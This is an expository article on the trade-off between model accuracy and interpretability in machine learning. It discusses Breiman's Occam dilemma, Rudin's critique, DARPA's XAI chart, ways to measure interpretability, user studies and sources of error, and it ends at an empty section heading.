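# The trade-off between performance and interpretability in supervised and reinforcement learning

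## What is traded against what?

In machine learning, a computer builds a rule from data instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The resulting rule, called a model, takes in a description of a case and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis for a set of test results or a steering command for a view of the road. People who rely on a model usually want performance, meaning that the model does its task well on cases that weren't used to build it. Many also want interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how the model gets from input to output. Some researchers hold that more of one generally means less of the other, while others think this is often false.

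### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, the data are labelled examples, each an input paired with the right answer. A learning algorithm searches a model class (the set of functions it may choose from, such as all decision trees with at most eight leaves) for a function that fits the examples well. That function is then tested on new examples, because a model can score well on the old ones by memorising them.

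In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes a case from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and wanted to know which contained chlorine, a warning sign of toxicity, without paying a trained chemist to analyze each one. Breiman used a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of how heavy the fragments are when ions break the molecule apart. The agency had 30,000 compounds of known structure, of which 25,000 were used for training and 5,000, picked at random, for testing. The tree drew its questions from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum. It correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

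A much smaller tree shows what it means to follow a model. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and has a table of past borrowers with ten columns. The algorithm returns a tree with three questions. Has the applicant missed a payment in the last year? If not, is her debt more than half her yearly income? If she has missed one, has she held her job for at least two years? Every applicant answers two of the three questions and gets a prediction. A loan officer can memorize this tree and can also disagree with it. If it refuses someone who missed a payment and changed jobs last spring, an officer who thinks the refusal is foolish can see which question led to it.

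A small neural network trained on the same table might pass the ten inputs through two layers of 50 units each. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final unit turns the results into a probability of repayment. The network has 3,151 adjustable numbers (550 in the first layer, 2,550 in the second and 51 at the output), and training repeatedly changes all of them slightly to reduce the error on the examples.

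The bank can print the 3,151 numbers on a few sheets of paper, but none of them has to represent anything like "missed a payment". An officer who worked through the network by hand for one applicant would do about 3,000 multiplications and still have little idea what would have changed the answer. For the purposes of the trade-off, the network is a black-box model because it is too large or tangled for a person to follow, even when every parameter is visible. Only a comparison on the test set can show whether it predicts repayment better than the three questions do.

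### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no answer key. An agent, which is a program that acts, starts in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward and lands in a new state, where it picks again. The rule by which it picks is its policy. The aim is a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often the sum discounts later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

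G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with a charging dock on square 5. The state is the square it stands on, and the actions are "left" and "right". The reward is −1 for each move, except the move onto the dock, which gives +10 and ends the episode. From square 2, the policy "always go right" gets rewards of −1, −1 and +10. Its return is 8 without discounting, and −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A policy that picks each direction by coin toss will usually take more moves to reach the dock and get a lower return.

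Supervised learning measures performance by accuracy or by a loss that adds up the errors, while reinforcement learning uses the return, normally averaged over many episodes. In reinforcement learning, a mistake can also affect later decisions. A wrong move in the corridor changes the square from which the robot must move next, whereas a wrong prediction about one borrower does not change the next borrower.

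"Always go right" is about as readable as a policy gets. A policy at the other extreme is a large neural network that turns camera images into motor commands, and it raises the same difficulty as the bank's network.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to give the loan officer something she can read. The bank can restrict the form of the model before training so that the trained model is short enough to follow. The three-question tree is an interpretable model of this sort, because the tree she reads is also what makes the prediction. Or the bank can keep its neural network and produce a post hoc explanation, a separate account of the network's output. For example, it can run thousands of applicants through the network, record the outputs and fit a small tree to them. The officer then reads the small tree, while the network still makes the decisions.

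The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks people should stop using the word "explanation" for such approximations. If the small tree matched the network perfectly, she points out, the bank could throw the network away and use the tree, so the tree must be wrong somewhere. A tree that agrees with the network on 90% of applicants gives a wrong account for the other 10%, and an officer who cannot tell which applicants those are has reason to doubt the account in every case.

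Agreement on the answers would not be enough anyway, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems not to be linear. It is entirely possible, on Rudin's reading, that the score makes no use of race beyond those correlations. The formula is proprietary, so outsiders could not simply look. (Rudin counts secrecy of this kind as a second way of being a black box. It is a separate problem from complexity: publication would cure it, and publishing the bank's 3,151 numbers cures nothing.)

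A post hoc explanation does not affect performance, because the black box's predictions stay the same, but the explanation may be false. Restricting the model's form gives the officer a true account but may rule out the most accurate function. The dispute over the trade-off is mainly about this possible loss of accuracy.

### The Pareto frontier

To say that one property costs the other, somebody has to put a number on both. Suppose the bank has trained four models and, as a crude stand-in for interpretability, counts the questions or weights that a person would have to read. (Better measures exist, and they do not always agree.)

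| Model | Parts to read | Accuracy on new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A, small tree | 3 | 84% |
| B, larger tree | 12 | 88% |
| C, sprawling tree | 40 | 86% |
| D, neural network | 3,151 | 90% |

The bank has no reason to choose C, since B is both shorter and more accurate. A, B and D form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is shorter without being less accurate, or more accurate without being longer. D is six points more accurate than A but has 3,148 more parts to read.

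The frontier moves when someone finds a better model. Suppose a new algorithm, run on the same table, finds a tree with 12 questions and 90% accuracy. B and D both drop off the frontier. There is still a choice between 3 questions and 12, but the network is no longer on the frontier, and a bank that had concluded from the table that it needed a black box for 90% accuracy would have been wrong. This is the main reason to be careful with comparisons between one readable model and one unreadable one. They show that a particular network beat a particular tree, but it is harder to show that the network would beat the best tree of the same size, because someone must have searched for that tree.

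### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001) is the usual reference for the claim that performance and interpretability conflict. The paper mainly criticizes his fellow statisticians, 98% of whom, by his estimate, assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced the data and then drew conclusions from the formula. A small minority treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for the algorithm that predicted best. Breiman sided with the minority, and one lesson he drew from its work was that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better.

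Breiman's evidence came from decision trees and random forests. A random forest is a collection of perhaps a hundred decision trees, each grown with some randomness, that classifies a new case by majority vote. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. To illustrate their interpretability, he described showing a room of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. One branch singled out District N, and on his way out he heard a judge say he had always known those people were dragging their feet. Forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how a hundred trees together produce a decision.

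The prediction grades are based on measurements. On each of ten data sets the forest made fewer errors than the single tree, but the size of the gap varied widely. In letter recognition, the error rate on new cases was 12.4% for the tree and 3.4% for the forest. On a diabetes data set, the rates were 25.3% and 24.2%, and few doctors would give up a readable model for that difference. The interpretability grades are Breiman's own judgement, not measurements. All the single trees came from one method, CART, which he had helped to develop in the 1980s.

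Breiman eventually rejected the dilemma. His biostatistician friends told him that doctors would choose a model they could interpret over a more accurate one. He thought they shouldn't have to choose, because the purpose of a model is to provide reliable information about how inputs and outcomes are related, and a complex model can do that too. In a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, guessing that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, reduced the error to 17.4%, and a forest reduced it to 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one input at a time and recorded how much worse the forest did. Two inputs stood out, and a forest given either of them alone had an error of only 14.3%. The weights in the logistic regression had pointed to two other inputs. He therefore advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand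 the result, which amounts to using a black-box model with a post hoc explanation.

### The DARPA chart

Fifteen years later, in August 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), covered classification of events in video and other media, as well as reinforcement learning for simulated autonomous vehicles. It illustrated the same idea with a picture and stated flatly that there "is an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Its example of high performance was deep learning (neural networks of many layers), and its example of easy explanation was decision trees.

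The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed prospective bidders a chart in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). It plots learning techniques, among them deep learning, random forests, Bayesian belief nets and decision trees, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. Their positions suggest a downward slope. The programme aimed to produce techniques that were easier to explain while keeping a high level of performance. The work it sought included interpretable models and what it called model induction, which is a form of post hoc explanation.

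The chart plotted no data. It has no named data set and no units on either axis, and Gunning's slide marks explainability as "notional". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha printed a version of the chart, called the whole chart a "notional graph", and wrote that there "seems to be" a tension, whereas the 2016 call had said that there is one. Matt Turek, a later manager of the programme, kept the word "notional" in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Rudin, who reprinted the chart in order to criticise it, also objects to the missing data. She adds that it is unclear which algorithms a real version should compare, since comparing a tree-growing method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair to trees. The slope may still be right, but the chart only illustrates what its makers believed and is not evidence for it.

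Rudin argues that for many problems, especially those with tabular data whose columns are already meaningful, complex models and much simpler ones often do not differ significantly in accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) calls Breiman's claim "not generally true" because when many different models perform about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. She allows that this may hold less for problems with little randomness in the outcome, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

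## How can interpretability be measured?

The table of the bank's four models used the number of parts as a proxy for interpretability. A different proxy can change how the models rank and, with that, the size of the trade-off. Researchers have measured a model's structure, the computation needed to answer questions about it, and how well people can use it.

### Counting parts

Researchers usually measure a tree by its number of leaves (the end points, which hold its outputs) and its depth (the length of the longest chain of questions from the top to a leaf). For a linear model, they count the inputs with nonzero weights. They also measure policies by inference time and program size, and language models by the size of a circuit, the small part of a neural network that is enough to carry out one behaviour.

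The number of parts in a model and the number of steps needed to work out one prediction are both measures of complexity, but they can rank models differently. A decision tree that asks each loan applicant ten yes-or-no questions, with a different follow-up after each answer, has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, but a loan officer answers only ten questions per applicant. A linear model with 40 weights is much smaller, but each applicant takes 40 multiplications and 40 additions. The linear model is therefore about 25 times simpler than the tree by number of parts, but the tree is eight times simpler by number of steps per applicant.

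*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton) defines simulatability as whether a person can work out a model's output by hand from its input in reasonable time. It can be measured by the total size of the model or by the computation needed for a single prediction. A regulator reviewing a bank's whole lending policy needs to follow the whole model, while an applicant disputing a refusal needs to follow only the computation behind that decision. Lipton also observed that a small neural network may be easier to interpret than a very large tree, so model type alone doesn't determine interpretability.

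In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured the interpretability of a single prediction by counting operations. They rewrote the prediction code of a standard software library and counted every arithmetic and Boolean operation it performed on one input. In their example tree, an input that reached its leaf after five questions took 17 operations, and one that needed ten questions took 32. The score therefore depends on both the model and the input. Unlike a count of leaves or weights, it also puts trees, linear models and neural networks on one scale.

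*Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe, 2024) compares model types using a score that combines the number of parameters with subjective rankings of how interpretable each type is. On bicycle-traffic data from four cities, interpretable models with higher scores predicted significantly worse, but there was no such relationship among the black-box models. Because the score depends partly on the rankings, someone who ranked the model types differently could get a different trade-off from the same predictions.

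### The trade-off as an optimisation problem

Once somebody has picked a measure of complexity C, a learning algorithm can use it directly. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f. The penalised form of the problem is

minimise L(f) + λ·C(f)

and the constrained form is

minimise L(f) subject to C(f) ≤ k.

In the penalised form, λ is the increase in loss the user would accept to reduce complexity by one unit. In the constrained form, k is the maximum complexity allowed. Solving either problem once gives one model. To trace a frontier, the user starts with a high λ (or a small k), records the best model, lowers λ (or raises k) slightly, and solves again.

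The two forms do not always yield the same models. Suppose that, besides its trees with 3 and 12 questions, the bank could have one with 8 questions that makes 15 errors per 100 applicants. That tree would also be on the Pareto frontier. Here are the penalised scores at two penalty weights.

| Tree | Errors per 100 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 questions | 16 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
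| 8 questions | 15 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| 12 questions | 12 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

The 12-question tree has the lowest score at the smaller penalty, and the 3-question tree has the lowest at the larger one. These two trees tie at 17.3 when λ = 4/9, where the 8-question tree scores 18.6. No value of λ selects the 8-question tree, because it beats the 3-question tree only when λ is below 0.2 and the 12-question tree only when λ is above 0.75. Limiting the tree to k = 8 questions does select it.

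In a plot of errors against questions, the 8-question tree lies above the straight line between its two neighbours. Minimising the penalised form amounts to moving a straight line up from below until it touches a model, so no value of λ selects the 8-question tree. If loss and complexity are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) functions of the model's parameters, no model on the frontier lies above such a line, and the two forms trace the same curve. This is not guaranteed when complexity is a count of questions or leaves. A bank that varied only λ might conclude that no tree between 3 and 12 questions was worth using.

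Neither form helps us choose C. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that nobody would find a 5,000-node tree as interpretable as a 5-node tree, but that it is much less clear whether an algorithm should aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths.

### How hard the model is to explain by computer

Breiman's grades and the DARPA chart both rest on the assumption that trees are easier to interpret than networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) looked for a mathematical counterpart to this assumption using complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For a given kind of question about a model's decision, they counted one class of models as more interpretable than another if answering the question belongs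 to an easier class of problems for the first than for the second. They considered only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

One of their questions is the minimum change required. Given a model M, an input x and a number k, is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places and for which M(y) ≠ M(x)? For example, a refused loan applicant may want to know the fewest details she would have to change to get the loan.

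For a linear model, it is easy to compute whether at most k changes to the input would reverse the decision. The computer works out how much each possible change would raise the score, makes the k most helpful changes, and checks whether the result passes the threshold. For a tree, it starts at the leaves and works upwards, recording at each question the fewest changes that lead to the opposite decision. Both methods take polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a multilayer network, the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Barceló and colleagues prove this result by showing that a fast method for networks would also solve vertex cover, a graph problem already known to be NP-complete.

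They also analysed two other questions.

| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

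Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder than NP, and #P is a class of counting problems that they believe to be harder still. Networks are at least as hard as the other two classes in every row, which fits the common belief. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is hard, even though anyone can trace the path that led to it, because the path may include tests that made no difference. Counting exactly is hard for linear models, but Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for linear models but not for networks. They also show that, under an unproven assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, the minimum-change question is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

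These results describe worst-case growth, which limits their use for any particular model. If the bank's ten columns were all yes-or-no, there would be only 1,024 possible applicants, and a computer could run them all through the network and answer all three questions almost instantly. A linear model with 10,000 weights belongs to a class that does well on the first two questions, but no person could follow it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to the overall logic of a model, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends it to combinations of models.

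### What people can do with a model

The number of parts in a model is a useful measure of interpretability only if it predicts how well people can work with the model. The experiments that test this most directly were done from 2018 to 2022 and used short rules or small tables of data, not images or text.

Slack and colleagues tested their operation count on 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant ran a model by hand on one input, then worked out its output after a small change to that input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and tiny neural networks with three units to a layer. The researchers made up data simple enough for every model to get every test case right, so performance was equal and only interpretability varied. Participants saw the trees as flow charts and the other models as worksheets with boxes for the products and sums. As the number of operations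 rose, people took longer and gave fewer correct answers. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with networks, and they failed with the largest network, even though it had only three units to a layer, compared with 50 in the bank's network.

Lage and colleagues studied which parts of a model are hard to read. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that the rules predicted which foods or medicines would suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions were repeated. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both the food and medicine versions and in all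 three tasks. Counting a new concept and a repeated condition equally therefore gives a wrong estimate of how hard a model is to use.

Slack and colleagues report that in work by Lage's group involving 900 people, more complex rules made people slower but had no significant connection with their accuracy. In Slack and colleagues' own experiment, complexity made people slower and also led to more mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference, since long arithmetic by hand offers more chances for error than looking up a rule. Slack and colleagues also cite another experiment by Lage's group, in which people's responses guided an algorithm's choice among decision trees. The best structural proxy for interpretability was the number of nodes on some data sets and another measure, such as the average path length, on others. There may therefore be no single right measure C to use in the optimisation,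 even for trees.

People also do more with models than work out their outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, which had 1,250 participants, everyone who had a model saw the same predicted prices, and only the display differed. The model had either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either shown or hidden. A further group had no model. The two-input model was easy to memorise: $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

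People who saw these two weights guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind those who saw none. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-input model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-input black box. Both models' prices were more accurate than people's own, so following either would have improved their estimates.

The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula gives $1,516,000, an unreasonably high price. The most surprising result was that people who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. It did not happen in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people guessed all the prices themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, which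 had 800 participants, it happened only among people who weren't warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had given people too much to look at.

This is good evidence that a readable model doesn't automatically help its users catch errors. It is weaker evidence against readable models, because the participants were laypeople working quickly with a single linear formula. The researchers had found the apartment the model got wrong by reading the weights and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Someone who has time to study a model before it is used may benefit a lot from being able to read it, even if the person who later uses it case by case does not.

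### Accuracy against understanding on policy data

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both the performance and the interpretability of the same models. The 168 participants who worked in education saw models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail the final year of high school. The 168 who worked in real estate saw models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant was given one interpretable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP, a post hoc method that credits each input with a share of a single prediction. For each model, participants predicted the output for one case and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

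Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the forests on either task. Participants in both fields rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The individual models did differ clearly, though. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression named the right input. The 76 who saw the tree mostly split between three inputs, which got 30, 24 and 20 answers. Many picked the input in the question at the top of the tree or in one near the bottom, although the instructions showed which inputs mattered most. On the other task, people predicted the tree's output better than the linear regression's. Whether trees or linear models do better depends on the question, as in Barceló's table.

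The accuracy figures were close too. In the table below, precision is the share of correct alarms among the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest, which is as many as a school or tax office could have the resources to act on.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
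| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Logistic regression (participants did not see it) | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| XGBoost (participants did not see it) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that a black box may be the better model on both counts. They stress that black boxes led by seven points in precision on the housing data. But that lead came from XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, and no participant worked with the XGBoost model. The forest that participants saw was no more precise on the housing data than the single tree. The study therefore did not measure how well people understood its most accurate model.

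The tasks were also a poor measure of simulatability, because every participant, whichever model they saw, first received an overview that showed how important each input was. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess, without following any of the forest's trees, that it will predict a "fail" for a student with poor grades. Bell and colleagues accept this, and say that users can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works. That kind of understanding is real and may be enough for some jobs, but it is not simulatability. Each participant also answered only one yes-or-no prediction question per model, which they had a 50% chance of getting right by guessing, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were equally easy to predict. When participants were asked to identify the most important input, the overview had already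 given them the answer, so this task may mainly have tested whether a tree diagram or a formula distracted them from it.

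## Why would an interpretable model be less accurate?

The bank's tree with 12 questions made 12 errors per 100 new applicants, and its network made 10. Perhaps no tree of that size can match the network, in which case a tree with more questions would help. Or the bank may have had too few past borrowers to tell a good tree from one that fit them by chance, and more data would help. The algorithm may also have overlooked a better tree, in which case a better algorithm would help.

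### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, express this split as a formula. Let E(f) be the expected loss of a model f on new cases, and consider four functions:

- f*, the best function of any kind
- f_F, the best function in the model class F
- f_n, the function in F that best fits the n training examples
- f̃_n, the function that the algorithm actually returns

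Then

E(f̃_n) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

The left side is the excess error, which a perfect model would avoid. The brackets on the right are the approximation error (even the best function in the class may be less accurate than the perfect model), the estimation error (with finite data, the function that fits best may not be the best in the class) and the optimisation error (the algorithm may not find the function that fits best). Bottou and Bousquet average each of them over random training sets.

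Suppose that 7 errors per 100 are unavoidable, because borrowers who look identical in the bank's table don't all behave identically. The bank's results might then break down like this:

| Errors per 100 applicants | Tree, 12 questions | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 7 | 7 |
| Approximation | 2 | 0 |
| Estimation | 1 | 2 |
| Optimisation | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

Here, a perfect search for the best-fitting tree would close the two-point gap. The bank sees only the totals, so it might attribute the gap to the tree's form instead.

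Restricting a class of functions to its interpretable members either raises the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, because the best function in part of a class cannot beat the best in the whole class. The estimation error usually falls, because fewer functions could fit the examples by luck. For models that are linear in d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet bound the estimation error by a constant times √(d/n). They don't say whether the optimisation error generally rises or falls.

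On balance, restricting the class of models can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose the bank's ten columns all hold yes-or-no answers, the 1,024 possible kinds of applicant are equally common, and repayment depends only on the first column: 80% of applicants with a "yes" there repay, and 80% of those with a "no" default. One class contains only rules that use a single column. Another contains every possible rule, each written as a lookup table with one entry per kind of applicant. Both classes contain the best rule, so neither has approximation error.

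With three past borrowers of each kind, the lookup table predicts whatever at least two of the three did. Its prediction differs from the best rule's for about 10.4% of the kinds, and it misclassifies 26.2% of new applicants. A rule that uses only one column misclassifies 20%, since 3,072 borrowers are plenty to identify the right column. With fifteen borrowers of each kind, the lookup table's error falls to about 20.3%, so the one-column rule is barely more accurate. If repayment also depended on a second column, restricting the model to one column could make it less accurate.

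Counting parameters can exaggerate this advantage of small models. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds that depend on the magnitude of a network's weights, some of which remain meaningful when the network has more parameters than examples. So the bank can't conclude that its network has a large estimation error just because it has 3,151 weights.

### Boundaries that a model class cannot draw

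If points are spread evenly over a unit square and labeled "yes" when their first coordinate, x₁, exceeds their second, x₂, the linear rule x₁ − x₂ > 0 classifies every point correctly. An ordinary decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a fixed number, so it can only divide the square into rectangles and has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase.

Suppose the tree cuts the square into k vertical strips of equal width. Within each strip, it predicts "yes" below the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip and "no" above it. The misclassified points in a strip fill two right-angled triangles whose short sides have length 1/(2k), and therefore area 1/(8k²) each. Over all k strips, the error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k). With two leaves per strip, reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250 strips and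 500 leaves.

More data would never make the 50-leaf tree exact. But the linear rule is at least as easy to read, so the loss of accuracy comes from choosing a tree, not from interpretability itself. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* presents a method for growing trees whose tests can combine several inputs. One such test, whether x₁ − x₂ is above zero, is enough here, though a test that combines ten inputs would be much harder for a loan officer to use.

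In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree built from a set of simple questions must be to approximate a yes-or-no target under any distribution of cases. For limited sets of questions, including comparisons of one coordinate with a number, they prove that there are only three possibilities: trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the target; they can, but no function of the desired accuracy limits the depth they need; or one fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

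A decision tree can approximate a diagonal boundary across the unit square as closely as required, but there is no limit to the depth it may need. As the points crowd closer to the diagonal, the tree has to divide the square into finer strips just to do better than guessing. But if the two coordinates of every point differ by more than 0.05, ten strips with 20 leaves in total classify every point correctly, wherever else in the square the points lie. The accuracy lost by using a tree therefore depends on where the cases lie as well as on the shape of the boundary.

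Label noise can make the accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a more accurate one look smaller than it is. Suppose a random 20% of binary labels are flipped in both the training and test data. A model with error e on the clean labels then appears wrong on 20% of the points it classifies correctly and 80% of those it misclassifies, so its observed error is 0.2(1 − e) + 0.8e = 0.2 + 0.6e. The measured gap between two models is therefore 60% of the gap on clean labels.

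| Model | Error on clean labels | Observed error with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 0% | 20% |
| Tree, 50 leaves | 1% | 20.6% |
| Tree, 10 leaves | 5% | 23% |
| Tree, 2 leaves | 25% | 35% |

On 1,000 new points, the linear rule and the 50-leaf tree disagree about 10 times. With clean labels, the linear rule is right all 10 times. With flipped labels, it appears right about 8 times and wrong twice, so the totals are about 200 errors against 206. The tree's boundary is as inaccurate as before, but the visible gap has shrunk by 40%. (Rudin argues that noise also tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, the set of models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one, which makes it more likely that one of them is simple.)

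Trees do better when inputs matter only in combination. For example, a model might have to predict whether a hallway light is on from the positions of two switches, one at each end of the hallway. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, a relation called exclusive-or, and the four combinations of positions are equally common.

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input, which makes it more flexible than a linear model. In Rudin's example, a GAM can model the risk of reoffending as falling with age and then leveling off, while a linear model has to change the risk by the same amount every year. But a GAM still cannot predict the hallway light correctly for all four combinations of switch positions. The first switch contributes a₀ or a₁ to the total, depending on its position, and the second contributes b₀ or b₁. The model has to put a₀ + b₁ and a₁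 + b₀ above its threshold, and a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁ at or below it. This is impossible because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two. The model therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, and its accuracy is at most 75%.

A single interaction term solves the problem. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match, so it is 100% accurate. A decision tree with four leaves is also 100% accurate, and both models are small enough to memorise.

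### Good models that are hard to find

The hallway light also shows how an algorithm can fail to find a good tree. Most tree-growing algorithms are greedy. They choose the split that best separates the labels by itself, then repeat the procedure within each branch. The light is on half the time whichever position a single switch is in, so splitting on one switch first appears useless. If the data include an irrelevant column that happens to match the light slightly better than chance, a greedy algorithm splits on that column first. It may use up all its leaves before it splits on the switches, even though the class contains a perfect four-leaf tree.

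Rudin thinks Breiman overlooked this possibility when he gave trees a B for prediction. His method, CART, uses rules of thumb to choose questions and prune branches, rather than optimising an overall objective. She argues that he confused the performance of CART with the performance of trees or, in the terms of the formula, optimisation error with approximation error. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this argument. In its experiments, methods that search for the best tree overall produced smaller and more accurate trees on average than greedy methods. The difference did not shrink with more data, contrary to what some researchers had supposed.

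Greedy algorithms are popular because finding the best decision tree is hard. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Improving an existing tree can also be hard. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025) found in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* that it is NP-complete in general to remove as many errors as possible by adjusting a fixed number of the tree's thresholds. The problem becomes tractable when the data have few columns and each column has few possible values.

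Finding an accurate decision tree is still hard even if the tree may be somewhat larger than necessary. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proves this, starting from a map of towns and roads. An input marks some of the towns, and its label is "yes" if the marked towns are exactly the two ends of one road. A tree can first check a set of towns that includes at least one end of every road. If none of them is marked, the answer must be "no", so a smaller set allows a smaller tree. The paper also shows, for a padded version of this function, that if every such set is large, every accurate tree is large. An algorithm that found nearly smallest trees could therefore be used to find nearly smallest sets of towns. Finding the smallest set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate closely.

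At this stage the proof only rules out efficient algorithms for finding trees slightly larger than the smallest. Koch and colleagues then take r separate copies of the function and combine their answers by exclusive-or, which raises the ratio between the two tree sizes to the power r. With eight copies, a 10% difference becomes more than twofold. They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find an accurate tree within any constant factor of the smallest size, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems.

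Their result holds even if the algorithm can query the function on any input. The bank has this access when it fits a small tree to its network. Fitting a post hoc explanation can therefore involve the same computational obstacle as fitting an interpretable model.

These are also worst-case results, and Rudin reports that modern algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. Bottou and Bousquet note that when data are scarce but computing time is plentiful, longer computation can make the optimisation error insignificant. For trees, the time needed may range from short to impractically long, depending on the data set.

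### Interpretability as a constraint

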